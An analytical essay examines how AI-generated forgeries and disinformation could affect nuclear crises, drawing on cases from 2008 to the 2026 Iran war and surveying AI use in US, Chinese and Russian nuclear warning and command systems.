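Suppose ten analysts each need 15 minutes to check an item, so together they can check 40 an hour. Normally 30 items arrive each hour, and the analysts keep up. If a campaign of fakes adds another 30 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After six hours, 120 items are waiting, and a new item that might be a genuine sign that the rival is standing its forces down will wait three hours to be checked.

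The analysts could check each item less carefully, but then more fakes would get through. They could also ignore anything from unfamiliar sources, but they would miss some true reports. BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare* calls this a "verification paradox", though it is the same trade-off NORAD faces when it chooses how sensitive its sensors should be.

Even poor fakes can mislead when there are many of them. At an event held by the Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank, two members of the fact-checking group FactLink said that AI-generated disinformation is often easy to debunk but hard to contain because there is so much of it. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* describes another danger, "synthetic plurality", in which one operator controls many accounts that seem independent. An analyst who counted those accounts as separate witnesses would get the wrong answer even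 after reading every post.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect a "firehose of information" to overwhelm decision-makers in a crisis. This is probably a bigger problem over days than over minutes, because a leader with seven minutes to decide whether to launch won't be reading large numbers of social media posts. Intelligence agencies, unlike fact-checkers, can also ignore most of what circulates online, and they can use AI to sort the rest.

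### A true reassurance that nobody believes

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss the truth. Because everyone knows that fakes exist, people can benefit from calling a real recording fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* gives the example of Donald Trump, who falsely accused Kamala Harris's campaign of posting AI-generated pictures of large crowds. The Cipher Brief's *When deepfakes become doctrine* contends that Iran has deliberately circulated obvious fakes to make people doubt genuine footage too.

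In a nuclear crisis, officials might dismiss a genuine reassurance as a fake. For example, a country moves missiles for an exercise, and its leader explains this in a video. In the rival capital, an adviser who wants to strike first says the video could be fake, and others who sincerely distrust the country agree. The president then judges the missile movements without the video. The doubt is partly justified, because if anyone can produce a video of a calm leader, it is weaker evidence that the leader is calm, or even alive.

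The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, suggests that North Korea could use AI to make Kim Jong Un seem alive after his death. Foreign officials who thought this possible might also doubt a real broadcast, and so be unsure who controlled the country's weapons. Similar doubts have already proved destabilising in Gabon, where people suspected that a video of the ailing president was fake.

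Governments can reassure each other without video. They can speak through ambassadors or a hotline, or return missiles to their bases, a move that a rival's satellites can see. These methods are slower than a broadcast, and some may not work. Dumbacher wrote in 2025 that Washington had a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing. The US and Chinese defence ministries do have a telephone link, but China declined an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

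### A crisis over Taiwan, step by step

Lin's article includes three hypothetical crises in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation. They involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Drollette (2026) writes that AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts signalling, the words and actions nuclear-armed countries use to show their intentions. Drollette admits that the scenarios may seem implausible at first, but points to Russia's false claims in 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb".

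A forger would have different advantages in each setting. A NATO exercise involves real troop movements that Russia can see, so a fake would only have to make them look hostile. Outsiders know so little about North Korea's leadership that they might have nothing to compare a false statement with. On Taiwan, the United States has plenty of intelligence but poor communication with Beijing.

This example uses the Taiwan setting, but its details are hypothetical and are not from Lin. China is holding a live-fire exercise near the island when a video appears that seems to be a leaked recording of a Chinese general. He tells officers that the exercise is cover for an invasion, and that missile units may use nuclear weapons if the United States intervenes.

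| Stage | What has to happen for the crisis to get worse | What would probably prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The video spreads | US officials hear about it | Very little |
| Analysts examine it | They cannot rule it out within a few hours | Specialists notice errors in the general's voice, language or career |
| Agencies compare it with other intelligence | Nothing clearly contradicts it | Satellites and intercepted messages show missile units behaving normally |
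| Advisers brief the president | The president trusts the video more than the briefing | Advisers explain that nobody has verified it, and ask Beijing |
| The United States takes precautions | The president orders a visible alert of nuclear bombers | Advisers suggest precautions that look less like preparation for an attack |
| China reacts | Its leaders disperse their nuclear missiles | They deny the video and wait |
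| A warning sensor gives a false alarm | Officers believe it because they now expect an attack | A different kind of sensor shows nothing |

The fake would most probably fail when agencies compared it with other intelligence. Getting nuclear missiles ready involves vehicles, crews and messages, and the United States watches for all of them. An analyst who saw none of this activity would have good reason to doubt the general's words, however convincing the video looked.

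But if the president orders the bomber alert before the video is exposed, exposing it may no longer be enough to end the crisis. Chinese leaders can see a real alert, and if they respond by dispersing missiles, US satellites will detect a real dispersal. Both governments would then have accurate intelligence that the other was preparing for war.

Multiplying the failure rates of the checks together can greatly understate the risk if the checks would fail for the same reason. The table has four checks between the video's release and the bomber alert. Nobody knows how often each would fail, so the numbers here are made up. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would fail one time in 10,000. But a deadline would weaken all of them at once. Suppose that one crisis in 20 is so rushed that each check fails half the time. All four would then fail in one in 16 of the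 rushed crises. Those failures alone would occur in about one in 320 of all crises, roughly 30 times the first estimate.

### Do secret sources make fakes harmless?

A sceptic could reply that governments learn about nuclear attacks from spies and satellites, not from the internet. The war in Ukraine supports this view. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) discusses Voice of America's count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Most were frightening remarks or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. The paper identifies at least one exception, in late September and early October 2022, when both public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon. Officials who check for changes in the forces themselves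 can discount empty threats, and the same check should protect them from fake ones.

Secret sources are less useful if the president ignores them, and Dumbacher thinks policymakers may be more inclined to trust what they see on their own devices than an intelligence assessment. Some experimental evidence suggests this happens even to professionals. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes a NATO exercise in late 2025 in which Reality Defender placed deepfakes among accurate reports. Experienced war planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video, and ordered military action against an imaginary region called Valkenvania. The result is worrying but hard to apply to a real crisis, because the planners could not draw on years of knowledge about Valkenvania as they could about Russia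 or China. Reality Defender also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells deepfake detection.

Another objection is that deception is ancient. Drollette starts with the Trojan horse, and some years before AI could easily produce convincing video, Lin (2019) warned that a corrupted information environment multiplies nuclear risk. Older methods still work. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading claims and recycled images that circulated early in the Israel-Hamas war. Byman told Lawfare that deepfakes pose a familiar type of danger but have some advantages over earlier forgeries, including growing realism.

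Realism may be the least important of these advantages in a nuclear crisis, since capable intelligence services could make convincing forgeries long before AI. AI has made forgery much less expensive, and Lin stresses that it now takes far less expertise, so many more people can attempt it. Forgers can tailor a message to a particular audience's fears, produce it in their language, and release it within minutes of a real event, before anyone has established the facts.

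The most serious change is probably that more people can make fakes. A nuclear-armed state that fakes a threat from its rival may become a target in the war that follows, so it has a strong reason not to try. A small group far from both countries might be less cautious, and might even want them to fight. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two countries that a third party provokes. Generative AI gives many more third parties a way to attempt this, though it does not give them launch codes or a way to make missiles appear on radar.

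*Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie paper (Wilde 2025), recommends improving institutional protections against deepfakes instead of relying on digital ones. Dumbacher's proposals are institutional. She suggests requiring future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to allow time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind the decision. She argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. Extra time would be especially useful against a forgery, because the supposed speaker could deny it and a satellite could pass over the base.

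## What have fakes done in real crises so far?

Forgeries have fooled ministers, editors and millions of social media users during recent crises. But in the best-documented cases, no government is known to have moved its forces because of a fake made with AI. The forgery with the clearest military effect was a telephone call made without AI in 2008.

### A phone call that put an air force on alert

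On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, someone posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the attackers, and Zardari put the air force on high alert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Reuters reported, in a story carried by RFE/RL, that the alert lasted 24 hours. Pakistani officials said fighter jets also took off.

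The call was hard to disprove. Pakistan's information minister said it came from a verified number at India's foreign ministry, while Indian officials replied that a hoaxer could have faked the number. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making the call. But on 1 December an official at his ministry told American diplomats that he had made it, and she corrected this only two days later. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* takes these details from leaked US embassy cables. The ambassador suspected that the official had misread the situation because of talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. Adding to the confusion, Mukherjee really had telephoned Pakistan's foreign minister on the evening of the hoax, but he had not threatened anyone.

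Rice was worried enough to cut short a trip to Europe and visit both capitals. The hoaxer had reportedly tried to reach her too, but American officials ran checks and did not put the call through. A year later the Pakistani newspaper Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell.

If Dawn was right, a prisoner's phone hoax led nuclear-armed Pakistan to put its air force on alert for a day. The timing probably mattered more than the quality of the impersonation, because Pakistan's leaders already had reason to fear an Indian attack.

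In 2025 an impostor tried something similar, using an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to seek information from Rubio's counterparts, according to Baig, a researcher in Islamabad writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Baig sees this as a sign of how convincing voice scams have become. But an attempt alone cannot show how convincing they are, and Baig does not report that anyone gave the impostor information or that any military step followed.

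### Forged threats, speeches and explosions

In December 2016 a website called AWDNews published an invented story that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The article named the wrong person as defence minister. Pakistan's real defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and wrote on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* reported his post as a promise to retaliate in kind, which is stronger than what he wrote. Israel's defence ministry said the next day that nobody had made the threat, and Asif later deleted his post. Neither country is known to have changed the readiness of its forces.

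The forgery was plain text, so it needed no AI either. It is still worrying, because a senior official responded to a fake nuclear threat by publicly mentioning real nuclear weapons before checking whether the threat was genuine. Pakistan has no diplomatic relations with Israel, so he could not call in its ambassador. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* also describes a false report from August 2016 that the United States had moved nuclear bombs from Turkey to Romania. It spread around the world within hours. Meyer notes that official secrecy often prevents governments from confirming or denying such stories, which makes nuclear weapons a convenient subject for a forger.

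The best-known wartime deepfake appeared on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. It seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Hackers also got false claims about him onto a Ukrainian news programme, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The video was crude, with Zelensky's head stuck on a pale, motionless body. He replied quickly, and Meta removed the video from its platforms. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that people should not assume later fakes would be so badly made.

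Ukraine was also unusually well prepared. Its government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a fake surrender (The Quint, *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*). No Ukrainian unit is known to have obeyed the video.

A fake speech by Vladimir Putin was harder to dismiss. On 5 June 2023 hackers broadcast it on several Russian radio stations, and on television, according to DW. A voice very like Putin's announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded three border regions, and declared martial law and a general mobilisation. One station, Mir, said the hack lasted about 40 minutes. VOA's *Russian Radio Hacked With Fake Putin Message* (2023) notes that real incursions had been reported in one of those regions, Belgorod, and that Ukraine was preparing a counteroffensive. Officials in Belgorod and Voronezh told residents that the broadcast was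 false. The Kremlin denied it hours after the broadcast, according to RFE/RL.

This is the closest real event to the scenario that worries nuclear specialists, in which someone fakes an announcement by the leader of a nuclear-armed country. The fake did not mention nuclear weapons, and no other government is known to have reacted to it.

Two weeks before that, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon had briefly pushed the S&P 500 index of American shares down by 0.3%, while gold and government bonds rose, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) says the dip lasted ten minutes. The image seems to have spread widely just after the market opened at 9:30, and the local fire department denied the story shortly before 10:30. Kertscher,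 a fact-checker at PolitiFact, says the authorities debunked it within 20 minutes, presumably measured from when they noticed it. They could do this quickly because anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was not on fire.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most useful case because two nuclear-armed countries were attacking each other. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, Pakistan retaliated, and the two governments agreed a ceasefire on 10 May.

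On 8 May a fake video circulated in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that the country had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. He also appeared to say that Pakistan did not believe in war and wanted dialogue. Someone had put an AI-generated voice over footage of a December 2024 press conference. The Times of India, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal all reported the admission as real, and the television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip. All four later deleted or rewrote their reports, according to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. The most popular copy on X had about 825,000 views by 14 May.

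Indian leaders who believed this video might have concluded that Pakistan was losing and wanted to stop, and so underestimated its next attack. Nothing suggests that they believed it, and India's air force would have had its own evidence about which aircraft it had shot down. The editors had no such evidence, and journalists usually trust a general who admits his own side's losses.

A false story about the port of Karachi went further, with little help from AI. On 8 May a Hindu nationalist account wrote that the port was "in ashes", and others illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by ISD, a British research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that at least ten Indian news channels repeated the story. The next day the port's own X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port said hackers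 had taken over the account. For a while, anyone who checked the port's account, the most obvious authority, would have seen the rumour falsely confirmed.

Officials on both sides passed on false material:

- Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a post that used a picture of a 2023 naval drill as evidence of the attack on Karachi.
- A Pakistani government account posted a video that included a clip from the computer game Arma 3. It had 2.4 million views, and more than 20 hours passed before users attached a correction.
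- Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force "the undisputed king of the skies".

The Telegraph had published no such article. Geo News' *Fact-Check* concluded that the page Dar quoted appeared to be AI-generated, and Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found garbled text and a misspelt web address on it. The fake page was dated 10 May, the day of the ceasefire, so Dar's speech came too late to affect the fighting. But the incident shows that an obviously defective image can get past a foreign minister and his staff when it flatters their side.

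Some of the false stories were about nuclear danger or who controlled Pakistan. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a report from a Washington think tank that studies organised hate, describes a campaign on the night of 12 May claiming that radiation was leaking in Pakistan. Around midnight, several prominent accounts published nearly identical posts with hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one added a forged government letter. Earlier, Indian channels had reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest after a coup. If foreign governments had believed this, they would have had to ask who controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The radiation story began after the ceasefire, and no government is known to have acted on either story.

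Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* makes a more alarming claim that is harder to confirm. It says that after India struck the Nur Khan airbase on 10 May, people shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. The article gives no source for the recording. Neither Khan and colleagues nor ISD mention it, although both looked for the most prominent falsehoods of those days. If the recording existed, it would be the most relevant fake of the conflict, so the claim needs better evidence than a sentence in a commentary.

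AI was a growing part of the problem but not the largest. Khan and colleagues collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and found that old or unrelated footage was the most common kind of misinformation on both sides. Still, one of the most viral posts, with 9.6 million views, was an AI-generated picture of a ruined cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, only 73, or about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. The researchers found these posts by starting from known falsehoods, so the figures don't measure how much of what people saw was false. *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026), from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, also describes a steady rise in disinformation during the conflict and a growing role for AI.

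Both governments favoured their own side in handling claims about the conflict. India's official fact-checking unit refuted more than 60 claims, many of them about supposed Pakistani victories, and the government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, according to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. Pakistan lifted a ban on X, which media in both countries said was meant to help it spread its own version of events. India did not confirm until June that it had lost any jets, which gave people nearly a month to invent the details. The fabrications continued after that, and in August Pakistani users shared a deepfake of India's army chief admitting to the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers, as Dawn reported.

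Khan and colleagues conclude that disinformation contributed to escalation and pushed decision-makers towards more rigid positions. That is plausible, but their evidence covers what people posted and how many others saw it, and they do not trace any fake to a decision by either government. The attack at Pahalgam and the strikes that followed are enough to explain why the fighting grew. The ceasefire came while false reports of victory were still circulating in both countries. Such reports might have made it easier to stop, since each government could announce the ceasefire to a public that already believed it had won.

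### The Iran war of 2026

Fact-checkers saw far more AI-generated material when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said within days that the war might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes. The New York Times found more than 110 in two weeks, according to The Decoder. But Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) lists at least 15 real videos with false captions and eight AI images among the misleading items it had identified by mid-March.

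One of the fakes reached President Trump, by his own account. Videos seemed to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and a post claiming that Iran had sunk it had 8 million views by midday on 2 March, according to PolitiFact. US Central Command had denied on 1 March that the ship was hit. Trump told reporters on 16 March that he had called a general and said, "What's with the Abraham Lincoln? It looks like it's burning down." The general answered that nobody had even fired a bullet at it. Trump's account appears in *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents.

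A fake caught the attention of the one person who can order an American nuclear strike. The deception lasted about as long as a phone call, because Trump sensibly asked someone who would know. But this was the easiest kind of fake to check, because the ship belonged to the United States.

In the same remarks, Trump made the opposite mistake, saying that Iran's "kamikaze" boats did not exist and that images of them were AI-generated. According to Shepparton News, Reuters had verified footage, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of what appeared to be Iranian boats packed with explosives attacking two fuel tankers and killing at least one crew member. Whether Trump sincerely doubted the boats or found it convenient to deny them, his dismissal of evidence of a real attack just after learning that another video was false shows how the liar's dividend works.

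The AI Frontiers article on AI and nuclear war says that US and Pakistani leaders have "reacted to and pushed" AI-generated imagery online. Trump's phone call and Dar's speech partly support this. Trump reacted to a fake, and Dar, the Pakistani foreign minister, promoted one, though he did so in parliament. Dumbacher's observation that Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes gives some support to the rest of the claim, but it does not show that he has presented a forged image of the fighting as real. The article also says that deepfakes have misled the heads of nuclear powers. Trump was misled about the carrier only for the minutes before the general answered.

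Forged satellite images were a newer feature of this war. Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, published "before" and "after" pictures that it said showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar, according to Chopra of the news agency AFP. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) traced the pictures to a Google Maps image of a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture contained buildings that were missing from the "before" picture, and an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. But Iranian missiles had hit the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images showed damage to the one in Bahrain, including to a white dome visible in the forgery. An analyst who concluded that the bases were unharmed because the picture was fake would have been wrong.

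Independent checking also slowed. The Decoder reports that Planet Labs, a company that sells satellite images, extended its delay on pictures of the region from four days to two weeks. The delay would barely affect governments with their own satellites, but journalists and smaller countries rely on commercial images to test such claims. Several leading German publications, including Der Spiegel, published AI-generated images that had reached them through a network of photo agencies.

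### How well do people and software spot fakes?

These cases show how fact-checkers catch fakes, but not how many they miss. A fake that nobody detects never appears in a fact-check, and an intelligence agency that fell for one would probably keep that secret.

The video of the Pakistani general is a good example of what works. On the day it was posted, at least one X user said AI seemed to have altered it, according to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025). Alt News noticed that the general's lips did not match the words, searched for matching images and found the original press conference, with the same journalists sitting in the same order in the same clothes. Chatterjee published a similar finding, with an analysis by Hany Farid, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* on the afternoon of 9 May. Both countries had reported heavy shelling and strikes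 during the night between the video's appearance and Chatterjee's article.

Automatic detectors gave mixed results on the same clip. One tool rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated but the pictures only 3%, which was accurate, because most of the pictures were real. Someone who ran only an image detector would have cleared the video. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* tried seven audio detectors, and five of them reported with high confidence that the voice was synthetic. An official with only one of the other two might have reached the wrong conclusion. Detectors trained on similar recordings may also fail on the same clips.

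Chatbots did worse. The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* found that during an earlier conflict between the two countries, X's chatbot Grok, in replies to users, repeatedly misidentified an AI-generated video of missile trucks driving out of a mountainside as real, although rocks in the video moved by themselves. Users also turned to Grok during the fighting between India and Pakistan, but some of its verdicts came days late.

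As with a missile alarm, how far a detector's result can be trusted depends on the prior, which here is the share of videos that are fake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If one video in 20 is fake, then out of 1,000 videos the detector flags 45 fakes and about 48 genuine ones, so a flagged video is slightly more likely to be real. If half of the videos are fake, 95% of the flagged videos are fake, but nearly 10% of the videos that pass are fake too. A government that relied on such a tool would therefore dismiss true reports when fakes are rare, and it would accept false ones when fakes are common.

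A perfect deepfake detector would still miss most of the falsehoods in Full Fact's list, because a real video with a false caption contains nothing synthetic. One video showed a real plane crash in Philadelphia but was captioned as Karachi. To discover the error, someone had to recognise the footage or search for its source.

There is less evidence about how fakes affect senior officials' decisions. Mishra describes a European Leadership Network workshop where former high-level decision-makers thought that deepfakes would make it harder to identify the key facts under time pressure. They discussed the problem, but the workshop did not test whether a fake would change their minds. The NATO exercise involving the imaginary region of Valkenvania did show fakes to military planners, but planners do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither event shows how a president would respond to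 a forgery during a missile warning.

### Is exposure within hours fast enough?

In most of these cases a credible denial came within about a day. The table shows how long it took and what provided it.

| Forgery | Time to a credible denial | Source of the denial | Known military step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian threat to Pakistan, 2008 | Up to five days, because Indian officials contradicted each other | Mukherjee and other Indian officials | Pakistan's air force on alert |
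| Israeli nuclear threat, 2016 | About a day | Israel's defence ministry | None |
| Zelensky's surrender, 2022 | Within a day | Zelensky | None |
| Explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 | Less than an hour | Local fire department | None |
| Putin's mobilisation speech, 2023 | Hours | The Kremlin | None |
| Pakistani general's admission, 2025 | About a day | Fact-checkers who found the original footage | None traced to the video |
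| Burning US aircraft carrier, 2026 | One phone call, for Trump | An American general | None |

Nearly all of these denials would have come in time for a decision that takes days, such as whether to begin a conventional attack, but several would have come too late for a precaution that a leader might order within an hour or two, such as putting bombers on alert. In 2008, Pakistan's air force was already on alert while diplomats were still trying to find out who had called.

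A president with about seven minutes to respond to a missile warning could not wait for any of the public denials in the table. If a sensor gave a false alarm while officials still believed a fake, the fake would probably not be corrected before the president had to decide. The 2008 call left Pakistan's military watching for an Indian attack for 24 hours, and a radar could have malfunctioned during that time.

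Officials got answers fastest when they could check their own ship or a nearby building, and slowest when they had to ask a rival government what it intended and then decide whether to believe the reply. Nuclear crises mostly involve questions about a rival's intentions, so the case of the fake burning carrier, which Trump's general dealt with easily, is a poor guide to them.

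## How far have nuclear-armed states brought AI in?

No nuclear-armed state is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. The United States uses machine learning to process data from its missile-warning satellites, and it has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in a conventional war. Other nuclear-armed states publish much less. Most of the evidence comes from contractors, requests for bids and officials describing their intentions, so it is a better guide to what governments want from AI than to how well the AI works.

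The answer also depends on what counts as AI. Nuclear-armed states have used some AI techniques in NC3 since the Cold War, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023). These older programs are rule-based, meaning that engineers specify in advance how the software should respond to each input. They work well when the inputs are predictable and less well when a situation is uncertain. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, finds patterns in large amounts of data, and even its developers often cannot trace how it reached an answer. A government could therefore truthfully claim decades of experience with AI in its warning system without ever having used deep learning there, which is the kind of AI that worries most specialists.

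### American systems, function by function

| Function | How far AI has got in the United States | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | In use in missile-warning software since 2025; a separate filter for false tracks was due the same year | Space Force and contractor announcements |
| Intelligence fusion | In use in conventional operations; the Pentagon sought a faster tool for missile threats in September 2026 | Analysts' accounts; a public request for bids |
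| Planning | In use for conventional war; Strategic Command intends to use AI to speed decisions | Analysts' accounts; testimony to Congress |
| Communications security | Work under way | Analysts' accounts |
| Maintenance | Exploratory for land-based missiles; reported for some other nuclear systems | Trade press; a research survey |
| Force direction | No known use | Official policy, which keeps a person in the process |

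Sensor processing is an obvious use for machine learning, because warning satellites pick up so much that is not a missile. Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). A Space Force team proposed a filter that would use dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event.

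On those figures, the filter would cut the number of false tracks for every real one from 1,200 to 240. A track that passed the filter would be five times stronger evidence of a missile than an unfiltered one, but it would still almost certainly be false, so operators would need their other checks.

The perfect record on real events is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If real tracks were as rare as in daily operations, the trial included only about 80. A filter that missed 1% of real launches would still have about a 45% chance of catching all 80. The team may well have included more, but an unfamiliar kind of missile would still be a harder test. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that its engineers must add new weapons to the training scenarios as other countries develop them.

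Stengel also said the software would flag a doubtful track but still show it to an operator, who would make the decision. Anita McCorvey, who led the Space Force team, wanted to minimise what operators have to read. It is difficult to do both fully, because the filter saves operators less work if they examine every flagged track, and if they stop looking at those tracks, the software is in effect deciding what might be an attack. The Space Force planned to have the filter in service by March 2025, but does not appear to have announced that it met that date.

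A larger program, FORGE, is in use. It is the new ground system that processes data from the warning satellites. Space Operations Command announced that on 23 September 2025 a squadron in Colorado accepted a version that handles missile-warning data. SciTec, the contractor, says that AI and machine learning run throughout the processing software (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). That description could cover anything from cleaning up an image to deciding whether a bright spot is a missile.

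FORGE was first used for regional events, such as missile launches in a theatre of war. By early 2027 it should also support the squadron that keeps the country's round-the-clock missile watch, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. Its managers also want it to take in ground radar data, so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar track. This would speed up the confirmation that dual phenomenology requires, but the two kinds of sensor would count as independent only if the radars kept a separate route to NORAD.

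In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a broader system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would combine satellite images, live video, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. It should show new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It would produce displays for people and a direct feed to other machines, and its alerts could go to an analyst or start an automated process. Bids were due on 24 September, so the system is still only a list of requirements.

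The request does not mention nuclear decisions. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the request as part of missile defence, where crews have too few interceptors and must quickly decide which threats to fire at. A few seconds matter much more to these crews than to a president with several minutes. Pentagon slides described in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) also give AI a central role in plans for Golden Dome, the proposed US missile shield. Still, a tool that tracks missiles for interceptor crews would track the same missiles that staff might have to describe to the president.

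Requiring the software to record where its data came from would directly help prevent errors like those of 1979 and 1980, because it could stop an officer from counting one faulty source as several. Requiring each alert to carry a confidence score could cause trouble. If the score already reflects intelligence reports, an officer who raises it further because of the same reports will count them twice. A forged report could also enter the calculation this way.

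There is less to report on the other functions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays quotes this as a sign of growing momentum. But Cotton also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that little was in place.

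SpaceNews reports that the military is exploring AI for maintenance, to predict when parts of land-based missiles will fail. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) adds several uses that US documents and press reports suggest, including diagnostics for NC3 equipment and maintenance planning for the B-52 bomber. These uses are far removed from launch decisions, since a wrong prediction might leave a missile out of service but would not give a false warning of attack.

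Some other uses are mainly proposals. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with the known signatures of missiles, and software that would look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. The second might have been useful in June 1980, when a faulty chip put false missile reports into NORAD's outgoing messages. But the sensors were working properly, so the software would have had to monitor those messages instead.

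Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who have followed the subject for years, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their judgement fits the public evidence. The September request does not contradict it, since missile defence is reason enough to want such a tool.

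### What is known about other countries

Saalman finds that the United States has published the most about AI in its nuclear forces, with China a distant second. This ranking reflects only how much countries disclose, and a country that publishes nothing may still be using AI extensively.

China is building a network of radars and satellites for early warning. Saalman's survey of official, technical, media and industry reports links AI with decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N bomber. It also lists AI for guiding the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Some Chinese academics expect AI to make warning more reliable, while others fear it will weaken deterrence or intensify escalation.

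AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which mentioned nuclear decision-making. This is good evidence about the military's general priorities but weaker evidence about its nuclear systems, because China would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, and a request for radar software might not mention nuclear decisions even if the radar watched for nuclear missiles. Hidden progress would be most important in early warning, which will matter more to Chinese leaders if they adopt launch on warning.

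Public information about Russia is poor. Saltini reports that Moscow links progress in AI to its global standing and sovereignty, but that is little evidence of what its warning centres use. The best-documented Russian system is still Perimeter, which dates from the Cold War.

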